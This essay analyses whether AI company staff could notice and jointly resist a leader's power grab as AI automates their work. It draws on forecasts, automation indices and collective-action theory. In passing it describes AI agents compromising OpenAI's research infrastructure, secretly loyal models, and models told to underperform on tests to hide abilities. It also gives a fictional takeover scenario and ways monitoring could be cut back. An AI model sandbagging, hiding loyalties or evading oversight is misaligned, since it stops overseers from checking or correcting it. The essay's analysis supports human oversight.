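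The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts of AI progress, uses milestones that sound closer to the survival date. One is the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median forecasts for this milestone of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, and mid-2030 from his colleague Eli Lifland.

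By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

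METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change, but the public cannot see its most important evidence. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who thought METR's report was "missing too much", and it described many premises of the alarming forecasts as hotly contested.

A company could reach the automated-coder milestone long before its survival date. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both engineers and AI, 20 with engineers alone and 30 with AI alone. It has reached the milestone because it would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but a walkout by the engineers would still cut its output by 70%. The superhuman-researcher milestone is a better approximation of the survival date, because a company with such a system could probably continue frontier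 research without its researchers. It might still need people to keep the computing clusters running.

These forecasts give only rough bounds on the window. One version of the November model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, so the window could close within months. But in an August update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would not exist by January 2035. Within three months he had joined the others in expecting much faster progress, and his forecast could change again in either direction.

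Staff therefore have no date to plan around. thezvi argues that a good plan must work whether the breakthrough comes in 2027 or later. If a group of employees exhausts itself on one campaign in early 2027, their employer could still need them three years later, but they might lack the energy or members to campaign again.

### Why both fast and slow transitions cause trouble

Suppose staff need nine months to find one another, agree on demands and prepare to act. If the window lasts a year and they take four months to recognise what is happening, they will be a month late. A fast transition is at least noticeable. Agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and people who use the agents every day would notice a change of that size.

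If the window lasts eight years, staff have plenty of time to organise but no obvious time to start. If 15% of the staff leave each year and the company replaces them, only about 27% of the original group will remain after eight years (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). Many of the others will have joined when agents already did much of the work, and may see nothing unusual in it. Slow change also gives leaders more time to prepare substitutes.

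A sudden improvement in AI doesn't necessarily make the window short. A company whose agents improved enormously over one summer would still have to give them access to its systems, rewrite its procedures and learn which results to trust. Until it had done so, it would still depend on its staff, who would have clear evidence that AI could replace them. This might be their best opportunity to act, but it could be brief, since the company could use the new agents to speed up the reorganisation.

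### Whether companies will always need people

One objection is that the window never fully closes, because somebody has to supervise AI systems, repair machines, sign contracts and answer to a court when things go wrong.

AI companies encourage this view. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision. In a June 2026 blog post reported by The Decoder, OpenAI said it did not want a future in which everything is automated, though the post also listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three core goals. Supervision is real work at present. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), tasks that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. But one OpenAI researcher quoted by Infobae had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage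 in ideas for much longer.

The objection is probably right that companies will need some people for a long time, but they may not need the people they employ now. The chief executive can sign contracts, and if the law requires a responsible person, a company can comply without employing 3,000 people.

Repair and supervision are more promising for staff, but only where the work requires judgement that few people have. If supervisors merely approve an AI system's requests, the company could easily replace them with people who never object.

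A legal duty to keep qualified humans in charge could help if it specified what they had to understand and protected them from dismissal. It would work only while someone enforced it. A staffing rule would hardly deter a leader ready to seize power illegitimately, but it might expose the preparations while regulators could still act.

### Whether a failure could reopen the window

Leaders who think they can do without their staff may find that they can't. OpenAI's training pauses in the summer of 2026 are the closest thing to an example, although nobody there had tried to do without the staff.

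OpenAI discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

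The July failure gave people more to do. Teams had to rebuild their ways of working inside a more secure environment, and most of the Astra training that continued until 6 August was meant to test the new protections. OpenAI reported that the time staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that it grew faster after the July incident. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved over from other work. This serious failure made OpenAI want more safety work, whereas Dempsey had expected companies to lose interest in it.

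The pauses are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a walkout. OpenAI stopped some of its machines but kept its staff working, and a walkout would do the opposite. If anything, the episode suggests leaders can tolerate a two-week interruption to some of their most important training, so a two-week strike might not persuade them. The shift of computing power in August is also discouraging for anyone planning a research strike on a single model, because the company might work on another. But OpenAI's researchers found the other uses for those chips, and strikers could refuse to do that.

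The extra demand for staff may not last either. Once a company has built better monitoring, it can trust its agents with more work and may need fewer people than before the failure. If it had already dismissed most of its staff, it would have to hire again, but it could choose whom to hire. Former employees would know less about its systems the longer they had been away.

Leaders will also call people back only for failures that they want to fix. OpenAI's leaders had good reason to stop agents that had compromised the company's infrastructure. But a chief executive who intended a model to be secretly loyal to them would have no reason to call people back to fix it.

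## Whether staff could recognise the shift in time

A walkout would have to happen while the leaders still needed their staff, so the staff would have to see what was coming before the change was complete. Recognition in this sense has four steps:

1. Staff see that AI is doing more of the work.
2. They infer that the company is becoming able to do without them.
3. They judge what the leaders intend to do with that freedom.
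4. They find out that their colleagues have concluded the same, and the colleagues find this out about them.

An engineer can see from her own tasks that AI is doing more of the work. Judging the leaders' intentions is far harder, because an honest company and one preparing a power grab would do almost the same automation work. Both would want cheaper code review and agents that can restart a crashed training run at night.

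Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that her leaders are preparing a power grab, and the company then automates code review. She expects 95% of honest companies and 98% of dishonest ones to do this. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, her estimate should hardly change. Ten independent steps of this kind would raise it only to 6.7%. Suppose instead that the leaders refuse to let outsiders test the models for secret loyalties, which she would expect from 80% of dishonest companies and 20% of honest ones. That refusal alone would raise her estimate from 5% to about 17%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that she should watch which checks the company keeps more closely than how much it automates.

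### Why no single step seems worth resisting

The claim that staff will lose their leverage through small, ordinary-looking steps resembles the sorites, an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet someone who keeps taking grains ends up with no heap. Applied to AI staff, the argument runs:

1. Staff have leverage today.
2. Handing one more task to AI never ends that leverage.
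3. A step that doesn't end the leverage isn't worth a costly fight.
4. So no step is worth resisting.

All the steps together do end the staff's leverage, so at least one premise must be false. The claim that staff have leverage today is probably true, since Anthropic would apparently have failed the walkout test in October 2026.

The claim about one more task is false, since some handover must leave the staff with too little leverage to stop anybody. But the argument still works with a weaker and much more plausible premise, that staff can't tell which handover will be decisive.

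The claim about costly fights looks weakest to me on paper and strongest in practice.

Staff who judge each handover separately may not act in time. Suppose a company will hand over 50 tasks, one of which will end the staff's leverage, and nobody can tell which. The staff value their leverage at 1,000 and would lose 40 by striking. Each handover has a 2% chance of being the decisive one, an expected loss of 20, so no single handover justifies a strike. Yet over all 50 handovers the staff lose the full 1,000, far more than they would have lost by a strike that halted the series. They would do better to pick a stopping point in advance and hold to it, even though the point is arbitrary, but they would all have to pick the same one.

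Memory makes the shift harder to recognise. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline", in which each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and so underestimated the long decline. At an AI company, someone who joined in 2026 may think it normal for agents to write most of the code. Colleagues who were there earlier can lose their baseline too, since an engineer who hasn't written a program by hand for a year can only guess how long it would take her.

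Unlike a shifting baseline, salami tactics require a plan. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated them with a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and his parents never find a clear moment to object. A leader could take control of a company this way. But a cautious, honest company would also automate in small steps, testing each one before taking the next, so staff could not infer from gradual automation alone that a leader was plotting to take control.

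*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need human labour, and people may overlook how much this need protects them because every society so far has had it. If AI supplies the labour, people could grow richer while losing influence, and the prosperity could hide the loss. Staff who own shares in an AI company might miss their own loss of influence in the same way, because their wealth could rise fastest in the months when the company was becoming able to operate without them.

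The paper is less convincing on whether people would notice. Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that they would, but mostly reply that the process would be hard to stop, because companies would use their growing economic power to influence governments and culture. People could see this happening and still fail to prevent it. An AI company is also far smaller than a civilisation, and its employees can ask one another what has changed since last year.

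### Leaders who have not yet decided

In one scenario in the Forethought report, the US government centralises frontier AI development in 2030 in one project under a director called Nathan Reeves. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with systems that answer only to him. He later fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise the technology, and his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His robots eventually surround the White House.

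The scenario covers the researchers' replacement in one sentence and doesn't say what they saw or whether any of them objected, so it can't show that real researchers would fail to notice the shift. Reeves adopts the plan for secret loyalties after he has replaced the researchers, so even a researcher who knew his intentions before then might have found no plot. But she could have seen that he alone controlled the new systems.

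Forethought considers it most plausible that someone who ends up seizing power starts out wanting much less power. It also points out that leaders have reasons to want loyal AI systems even if they never intend to seize power. Leaders also have some legitimate authority, so it is often right for a company's AI to do what they ask.

During the transition window, the leaders may not have settled intentions for staff to discover. It is more useful to ask what would stop the leaders if they changed their minds later. Staff can answer that by finding out who can alter the models, who reviews the changes and whether anyone outside the company can check. They can ask about these things without accusing anybody of plotting.

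### What staff know about their own work

AI staff are better placed than most workers in history to notice their work being automated, because they build the systems that do it and use them every day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview about quadrupled their output.

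By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

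Individual staff could become twelve times as productive while the company becomes only twice as productive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0). An engineer whose work had sped up might think the company could almost manage without people, while a colleague with a queue of code to review might think it was far from able to.

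Some staff have already concluded that they will lose their jobs. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Canada's parliament that he had asked engineers at AI companies what they would do once they succeeded and had no jobs. According to the record on openparliament.ca, some expected to be "clicking 'accept suggestion' all day" and others looked forward to a holiday. Duvenaud took this to mean that nobody had thought it through. He added that employees discuss their views openly on Twitter.

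This is one critic's recollection of an unknown number of conversations. The engineers talked about how they would spend their time, but apparently not about what their employers could do without them. Someone who accepts suggestions all day still has a job but very little leverage. Staff can therefore foresee the end of their careers without thinking about losing their leverage.

Concern about automation is common among AI company staff. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said about 1,337 employees had backed a statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

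Specialists can misjudge how fast AI development is moving. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They did not have Anthropic's internal data at the time, so the episode is stronger evidence of the value of access than of what staff can see. It does suggest that an employee without access to her company's best models or results could be just as surprised.

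Experts also disagree about how significant automated AI research is. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, called it a potential source of "major strategic surprise", but some people regard AI as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use. So two colleagues could agree on every fact about their team's work and still disagree about whether that work threatened their leverage.

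### What the companies measure

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gave the main levels:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involved |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks under close human direction |
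| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI works with no human in the loop |

Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that the company drew on internal records, including Slack messages. The company used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged that there was no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carried risk. If the ratings were inflated equally in both months, the rise would still be real, but part of it could be a measurement error if a newer model rated the same work higher. The August figure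 was also probably out of date when the company published it in mid-September, because the share had recently been rising by about four percentage points a month.

Even an accurate index would not show whether staff were dispensable. When Claude leads a task, a person still writes the prompt and supervises. The task counts as AL4 whether any competent colleague could take over that role or only one person could spot the mistakes that would ruin a training run.

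OpenAI's count of how often people had to step in to help its agents has the same limitation, because a hint that anybody could have given counts the same as help that depended on ten years' experience.

Research speed is another common measure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

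METR's November estimate of roughly two refers to how fast the models improve, and METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, so the estimate does not necessarily refute what Anthropic said in August. If that share is right, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 (1 + 0.8 × 1). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that the estimate ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Infobae noted METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

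How much AI speeds up a company's research may not indicate whether the company could do without its researchers. If it replaced them all with AI systems of equal ability and speed, research would go no faster, but the company would no longer need the researchers. If AI instead made every researcher ten times as fast but could do nothing alone, research would still stop if they left.

Anthropic has asked a few staff something closer to the right question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. That judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The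 size alone is a serious problem, because even if all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have thought otherwise, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### What internal deployment conceals

The systems most likely to replace AI staff may never reach the public. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside the companies first, and some never to be released. A company can benefit commercially by using such a system to automate the work of its AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable labour, and keeping the system internal gives competitors less to learn from.

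Outsiders can therefore miss an acceleration in progress. METR found that Anthropic had trained several models between July and October 2026 without releasing them. Those models made the acceleration visible, but thezvi argued that someone looking only at public models could believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Most staff could presumably see more than that, but this may not last. Forethought expects companies to restrict access to their most powerful models as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive might be exempt, and could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it would increase productivity or reduce legal liability. Leaders could also hide a secretly loyal model's real abilities from everyone else by telling it to do badly on tests.

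Dividing a project among teams can hide it even from people who know their own part well. For example, one team might train a model to follow the chief executive's instructions more reliably because it has been misreading them. A second team might let the model edit training code, and a third might cut back the logs to save storage. Each team would have a sensible reason for its work, but together they would have produced a model that obeys one person, can alter its successors and leaves few records of what it does. The chief executive may be the only person who knows about all three changes.

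Some safety measures would make it harder for staff to recognise the shift. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting access to advanced internal systems according to need and possibly security clearance. This should make theft and misuse harder, but it would also leave fewer people able to notice something wrong. To compensate, they propose sharing information about each system with cleared staff and government agencies, and creating a board to oversee internal deployment. How much this helps would depend on who grants clearance. If the chief executive does, the people most likely to object may never get it.

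The volume of AI work also limits what staff can see. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work a week for further review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reached a person. Staff therefore saw about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, chosen largely by software. This is a reasonable way to supervise so many agents, but anyone able to change the priorities could influence what the reviewers saw.

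Outside evaluators might help. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. That would make it harder to keep the public from learning what staff already know, but the evaluators might also miss anything leaders were hiding from staff.

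### Signals to fix in advance

Staff could agree now on which signals to treat as thresholds. Kulveit and colleagues leave open which thresholds mark a critical loss of human influence, and staff would have to answer a smaller version of that question.

Anthropic's safety policy had already set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, but in November people still couldn't be sure whether the company had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it appeared to have done so, according to thezvi. ETV Bharat reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

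Staff can only estimate a speed-up. The 95% interval around METR's main benchmark figure of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so if staff had agreed to act at 2, they could argue for months about whether the speed-up had reached it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other measures, such as how researchers spend their time and the share of research spending that goes to capital. These are useful for following a trend, but they also change gradually and can change for several reasons. For example, the share going to capital would rise if chips became more expensive.

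Events that either happen or don't are easier to recognise. Staff might choose some of these:

| Event | What it would suggest | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes a stage of frontier training with nobody in the loop | The company needs its staff less | The stage was simple |
| AI approves changes to training code without a named person's consent | A leader could alter models unnoticed | Human review was too slow |
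| Evaluators lose access to a model that leaders still use | Nobody independent can test it | The company feared theft |
| Leaders receive a version without logs | Nobody could reconstruct what they asked for | Legal confidentiality |
| The company refuses an outside test for secret loyalties | It may have something to hide | The tester was unqualified |

The first event concerns dispensability, and the other four concern the checks on leaders. Each has an innocent explanation, so treating any single event as an emergency would often be wrong. Suppose each of the four events about checks has a 20% chance of happening in an honest company over a year and a 60% chance in a dishonest one. At least one would happen in 59% of honest companies and 97% of dishonest ones. At least two would happen in 18% of honest companies and 82% of dishonest ones. Waiting for a second event would therefore prevent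 most false alarms, but it would miss more real cases and use up time that staff may not have. These figures also depend on the events being independent, and one security scare could cause several at once.

An agreed list would help staff learn what their colleagues think. An engineer who privately worries about missing logs doesn't know whether anyone else cares. If evaluators lose access to a model after the whole staff has discussed the list, each employee knows that the others will recognise the event, and that the others know this too. Private suspicions can't produce this common knowledge, however many people have them.

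The leaders would probably learn what was on the list, and a dishonest one could try to stop just short of each event. For example, evaluators might keep their access to a model but receive it a week late, then a month late. To prevent this, staff would have to define the events precisely, for instance by requiring that evaluators be able to test a model before any executive uses it. They would also need someone who could notice if an executive used a model first.

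## Whether staff would act, and act together

An engineer who learns that evaluators have lost access to a model may still do nothing. She may not want to resist her leaders, or she may be willing to resist only if enough colleagues join her. In both cases, her leaders would see an employee getting on with her work.

### What staff stand to lose and gain

Many AI staff own shares in their employer, and a walkout that frustrated the leaders would probably make those shares worth less. Speaking out can also cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024).

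An engineer might stand to lose $10 million by walking out, but be willing to give up $200 million, if she had it, to avoid living under a leader who had seized power. On self-interest alone, she should walk out only if doing so would make the power grab at least five percentage points less likely. She could hardly expect to have that much effect as one of 2,000 engineers, but she might if she were one of the last ten people able to keep the computing clusters running.

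In *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of revolutions, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) assumed that ordinary people ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small, and choose a side according to how taking it would affect them personally. If most staff think this way, having to live under the result gives them a good reason to want someone to stop a power grab, but only a weak reason to go first. Kuran's assumption fits a citizen among millions much better than an engineer whose departure would halt a training run.

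Trust in the leader may matter as much as money. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. The letter showed that AI staff can act together, but they sided with their chief executive against the people meant to oversee him. It is hard to know how many signed because they trusted Altman and how many because their colleagues were signing.

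Staff may also think that a rival would be worse. In *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that if OpenAI isn't safe, it may be worth helping a safer company such as Anthropic win the race. This gives OpenAI's staff a reason to leave and Anthropic's staff a reason to tolerate a lot from their own leaders. An employee who believes her company must win will hesitate to slow it down over a harm nobody can see yet, especially if she thinks the chance of a power grab is only 5% or 17%.

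Working at the company may change what an employee believes. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another post on the forum, warns that pressure to push AI forward "can distort everything lab employees think, do, and say". It cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, as having noticed the effect firsthand. The post is meant to warn engineers about these jobs, so it isn't neutral, but the effect would be unsurprising in any company whose staff spend most of their time with one another.

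Many staff joined because of a stated mission, and a leader who betrayed it would take away their reason for being there. Yet people who have made sacrifices to join something can be slow to criticise it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) that immigrants to the United States put off admitting any doubts about the country because they had given up so much to come. Once they could no longer repress those doubts, they tried unusually hard to make the country live up to its image. If researchers who joined an AI company for its mission behave similarly, they might become its most determined critics, but possibly only after the company could do without them.

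### Why willing people wait

Some staff would resist if others did too. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied decisions in which what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others take part. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of the group who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of zero would act even if no one else did. He gave strikes as an example, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. An AI researcher who must keep her job to stay in the country would probably have a higher threshold than a colleague with three job offers.

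His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two rioters, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would be willing to be second, so there would be only one rioter.

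In general, the share of the group acting at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share acting now and F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when the share acting no longer changes, which happens when F(r) = r.

The average threshold can therefore be a poor guide to what a group will do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme case of a group in which everyone needs only one other person to act first, so no one acts.

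| Thresholds in a group of 100 | Average threshold | People who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone has a threshold of 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third group is by far the most willing to act, yet no one in it does. The same could happen at a company where every engineer would readily stop work, but only after someone else had.

The spread of thresholds also affects how many people act. Granovetter considered groups of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. At most about six people act until the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, when the number jumps to nearly 100. He found no obvious sociological explanation for this jump. A leader who knew the staff's average threshold exactly could still be badly wrong about whether they would walk out.

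Chance can help a willing group get started. In computer simulations, Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act before they reached their threshold, or hold back after reaching it. A little of this randomness started some groups that would otherwise never have acted, and the effect was much stronger in larger groups. A large group is more likely to include someone who acts without waiting for the others, just as fifty essential staff are more likely than five to include one who refuses. Automation that reduces the staff therefore makes a chance start less likely.

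The simulated people don't lose their jobs, though, whereas a real company could suspend the first striker before the second had heard about the strike. Granovetter's basic model also assumes that everyone can see how many others have acted, which is doubtful in a company where people work in separate teams and often from home.

### What private worry can and cannot do

Kuran explained why opposition may be invisible even to the people who share it. In his model, a person's public position raises or lowers her reputation, and she suffers if she pretends to hold a view that she doesn't. While the opposition looks weak, most critics find it easier to pretend than to speak out. The strongest objectors speak first, which makes opposition slightly safer for the next people, so a government that seemed secure can lose its support very quickly.

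Kuran's main case is the Iranian revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. If hidden opposition could surprise the man organising it, an AI company's leaders and staff could easily misread a quiet staff meeting.

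The argument that staff would stop a power grab is weaker if they hide their opposition. A leader who expects a walkout has a good reason not to try to seize power, but opposition the leader can't see doesn't deter anybody. Staff who kept their objections to themselves might still defeat the attempt once it began, if enough of them then spoke up, but preventing it would have been easier and safer.

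The game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) points out in *Rational Ritual* that people can all know something and still fail to act on it. He describes two co-workers separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to get off for a drink, and each would like to go, but only if the other does. If one of them can't tell whether the other heard, she stays on the bus. Even if she sees him look up, she may stay, because she doesn't know whether he knows that she heard. They need common knowledge of the invitation, which eye contact would give them at once.

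This suggests that 500 private conversations about a missing set of logs could achieve less than one question at a company-wide meeting, where everyone hears it and sees the others hear it. Chwe observes that censors are usually hardest on public communication. A leader could do the same by inviting staff to raise concerns confidentially with a manager while closing the channel where they could all read one another's messages. This would look considerate, and the leader might even mean it kindly.

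Close-knit teams have an advantage here. News spreads more slowly among people whose friends are all friends with one another, but each of them is more likely to know what the others know. In an earlier working paper, Chwe modelled people who tell one another their thresholds through a social network, and concluded that bandwagon models overstate how fragile collective action is. If the 100 members of Granovetter's second crowd could announce their thresholds and believe one another, they would find that everyone would have enough company if they all acted, including the person who needs 99 others.

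Staff could do something similar with conditional pledges. Each employee would promise an outside lawyer to stop work if 300 colleagues did the same. The lawyer would publish the names only after 300 had signed, so nobody would have to go first. However, keeping the pledge would be harder than signing it, and 300 people whom the company could replace might achieve less than 30 whom it couldn't.

Staff who speak up also show the leaders whom to watch. A survey could reveal the staff's views without exposing anyone. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether she would refuse to help with a power grab. If 60% answer "yes", about 20% of the staff would really refuse (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6), but no single "yes" reveals much about the person who gave it. If the whole staff saw the result, it would become common knowledge. The objectors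 would still need to find out who the others were before they could plan anything together.

### Resigning in protest

Resignation is usually the easiest protest, because an employee can do it without persuading anyone and a skilled researcher can soon find another job. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from within "voice", and argued that exit can damage voice. In cases such as Nigeria's railways, customers who left did little to improve the service, and voice was "fatally weakened" because the people who cared most about quality had left.

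In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people, one quiet resignation could prevent a strike by the whole group. If the person with a threshold of 0 resigns quietly, the other 99 never act, because each of them needs to see at least one other person act first. But if she resigns in public and the others count this as acting, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually the whole group leaves. The effect of a resignation may therefore depend mostly on whether colleagues see it as the start of collective action.

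OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded employees in the first half of 2024, eight by Transformer's count. William Saunders resigned in February and Ryan Lowe left in March. Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe left in April, when OpenAI also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned in May. They had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people.

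Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. OpenAI then closed the Superalignment team and said it would integrate the group into its other research. Leike urged the employees who remained to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're building", but the company now had fewer people who were likely to push for safety.

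At least four of the eight, Aschenbrenner, O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike, appear not to have signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman, though Leike did call on the board to resign. About 5% of the staff didn't sign, so eight employees picked at random would have included 0.4 non-signers on average. The comparison is less striking because Transformer was looking for people known for their safety concerns, and it doesn't show how many other non-signers stayed. Still, it fits the idea that departures made the remaining staff more compliant, and most of the eight left without being fired.

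People on LessWrong often argue against quitting on the grounds that the company will replace whoever leaves with someone almost as good at making AI more powerful, who probably cares less about the danger. If 50 of the 100 most worried researchers left a company with 1,000 researchers, it would lose 5% of its researchers until it hired more, but half of its strongest internal critics. They also argue that those who stay can persuade colleagues, and can join them in demanding a pause once many employees are ready. A strike today might only get the strikers fired, but a strike in a year or two might work.

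That last step is the weakest during the transition window. An employee who waits for a better moment assumes her leverage will last until then, but automation may end it first. She may also change her mind while she waits, if the warning about pressure inside the companies is right. Staying makes most sense for someone who has already decided what would make her act and has told colleagues who will hold her to it.

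Staff could also stay and refuse some of the work. One view in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a LessWrong discussion, was that a company would rarely fire a safety-minded employee for this. It would sideline her instead, because a less useful employee is less trouble than a martyr. She would keep her salary and perhaps her access, but have little influence. If this is right, refusal by one person at a time does the leaders little more harm than resignation.

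Quitting can still do more than remove a critic. One participant in the same discussion thought the departure of an employee named Coxon was valuable partly because it led other employees to share information. In the 2024 debate about OpenAI, those who defended resignation thought leaders could at least learn from it how strongly people disapproved. These benefits depend on the person saying why she left. Hirschman distinguished emigrants, who stop caring about the place they have left, from émigrés, who keep fighting it from outside. A researcher who silently joins a rival is more like an emigrant.

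Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how mass flight to West Germany and growing demonstrations strengthened each other and together brought down East Germany's communist government in 1989. For most of the state's forty years, leaving and protesting had mainly been alternatives. This probably changed partly because so many people left at once, and so visibly, that those who stayed could see how widespread the discontent was. The eight OpenAI staff left over about four months, some with little public explanation, which is much closer to East Germany's earlier pattern.

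### Whether a smaller staff would find it easier to unite

As automation shrinks the group that leaders can't do without, fewer people have to agree. Some people expect this to make joint action easier, and one good reason to think so is that small groups communicate more easily. A group of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs of colleagues, most of whom have never spoken, while a group of 20 contains 190. Twenty people could learn one another's views over dinner, and each would know that the others had done so too. They would also have less reason to think that their own decisions made no difference.

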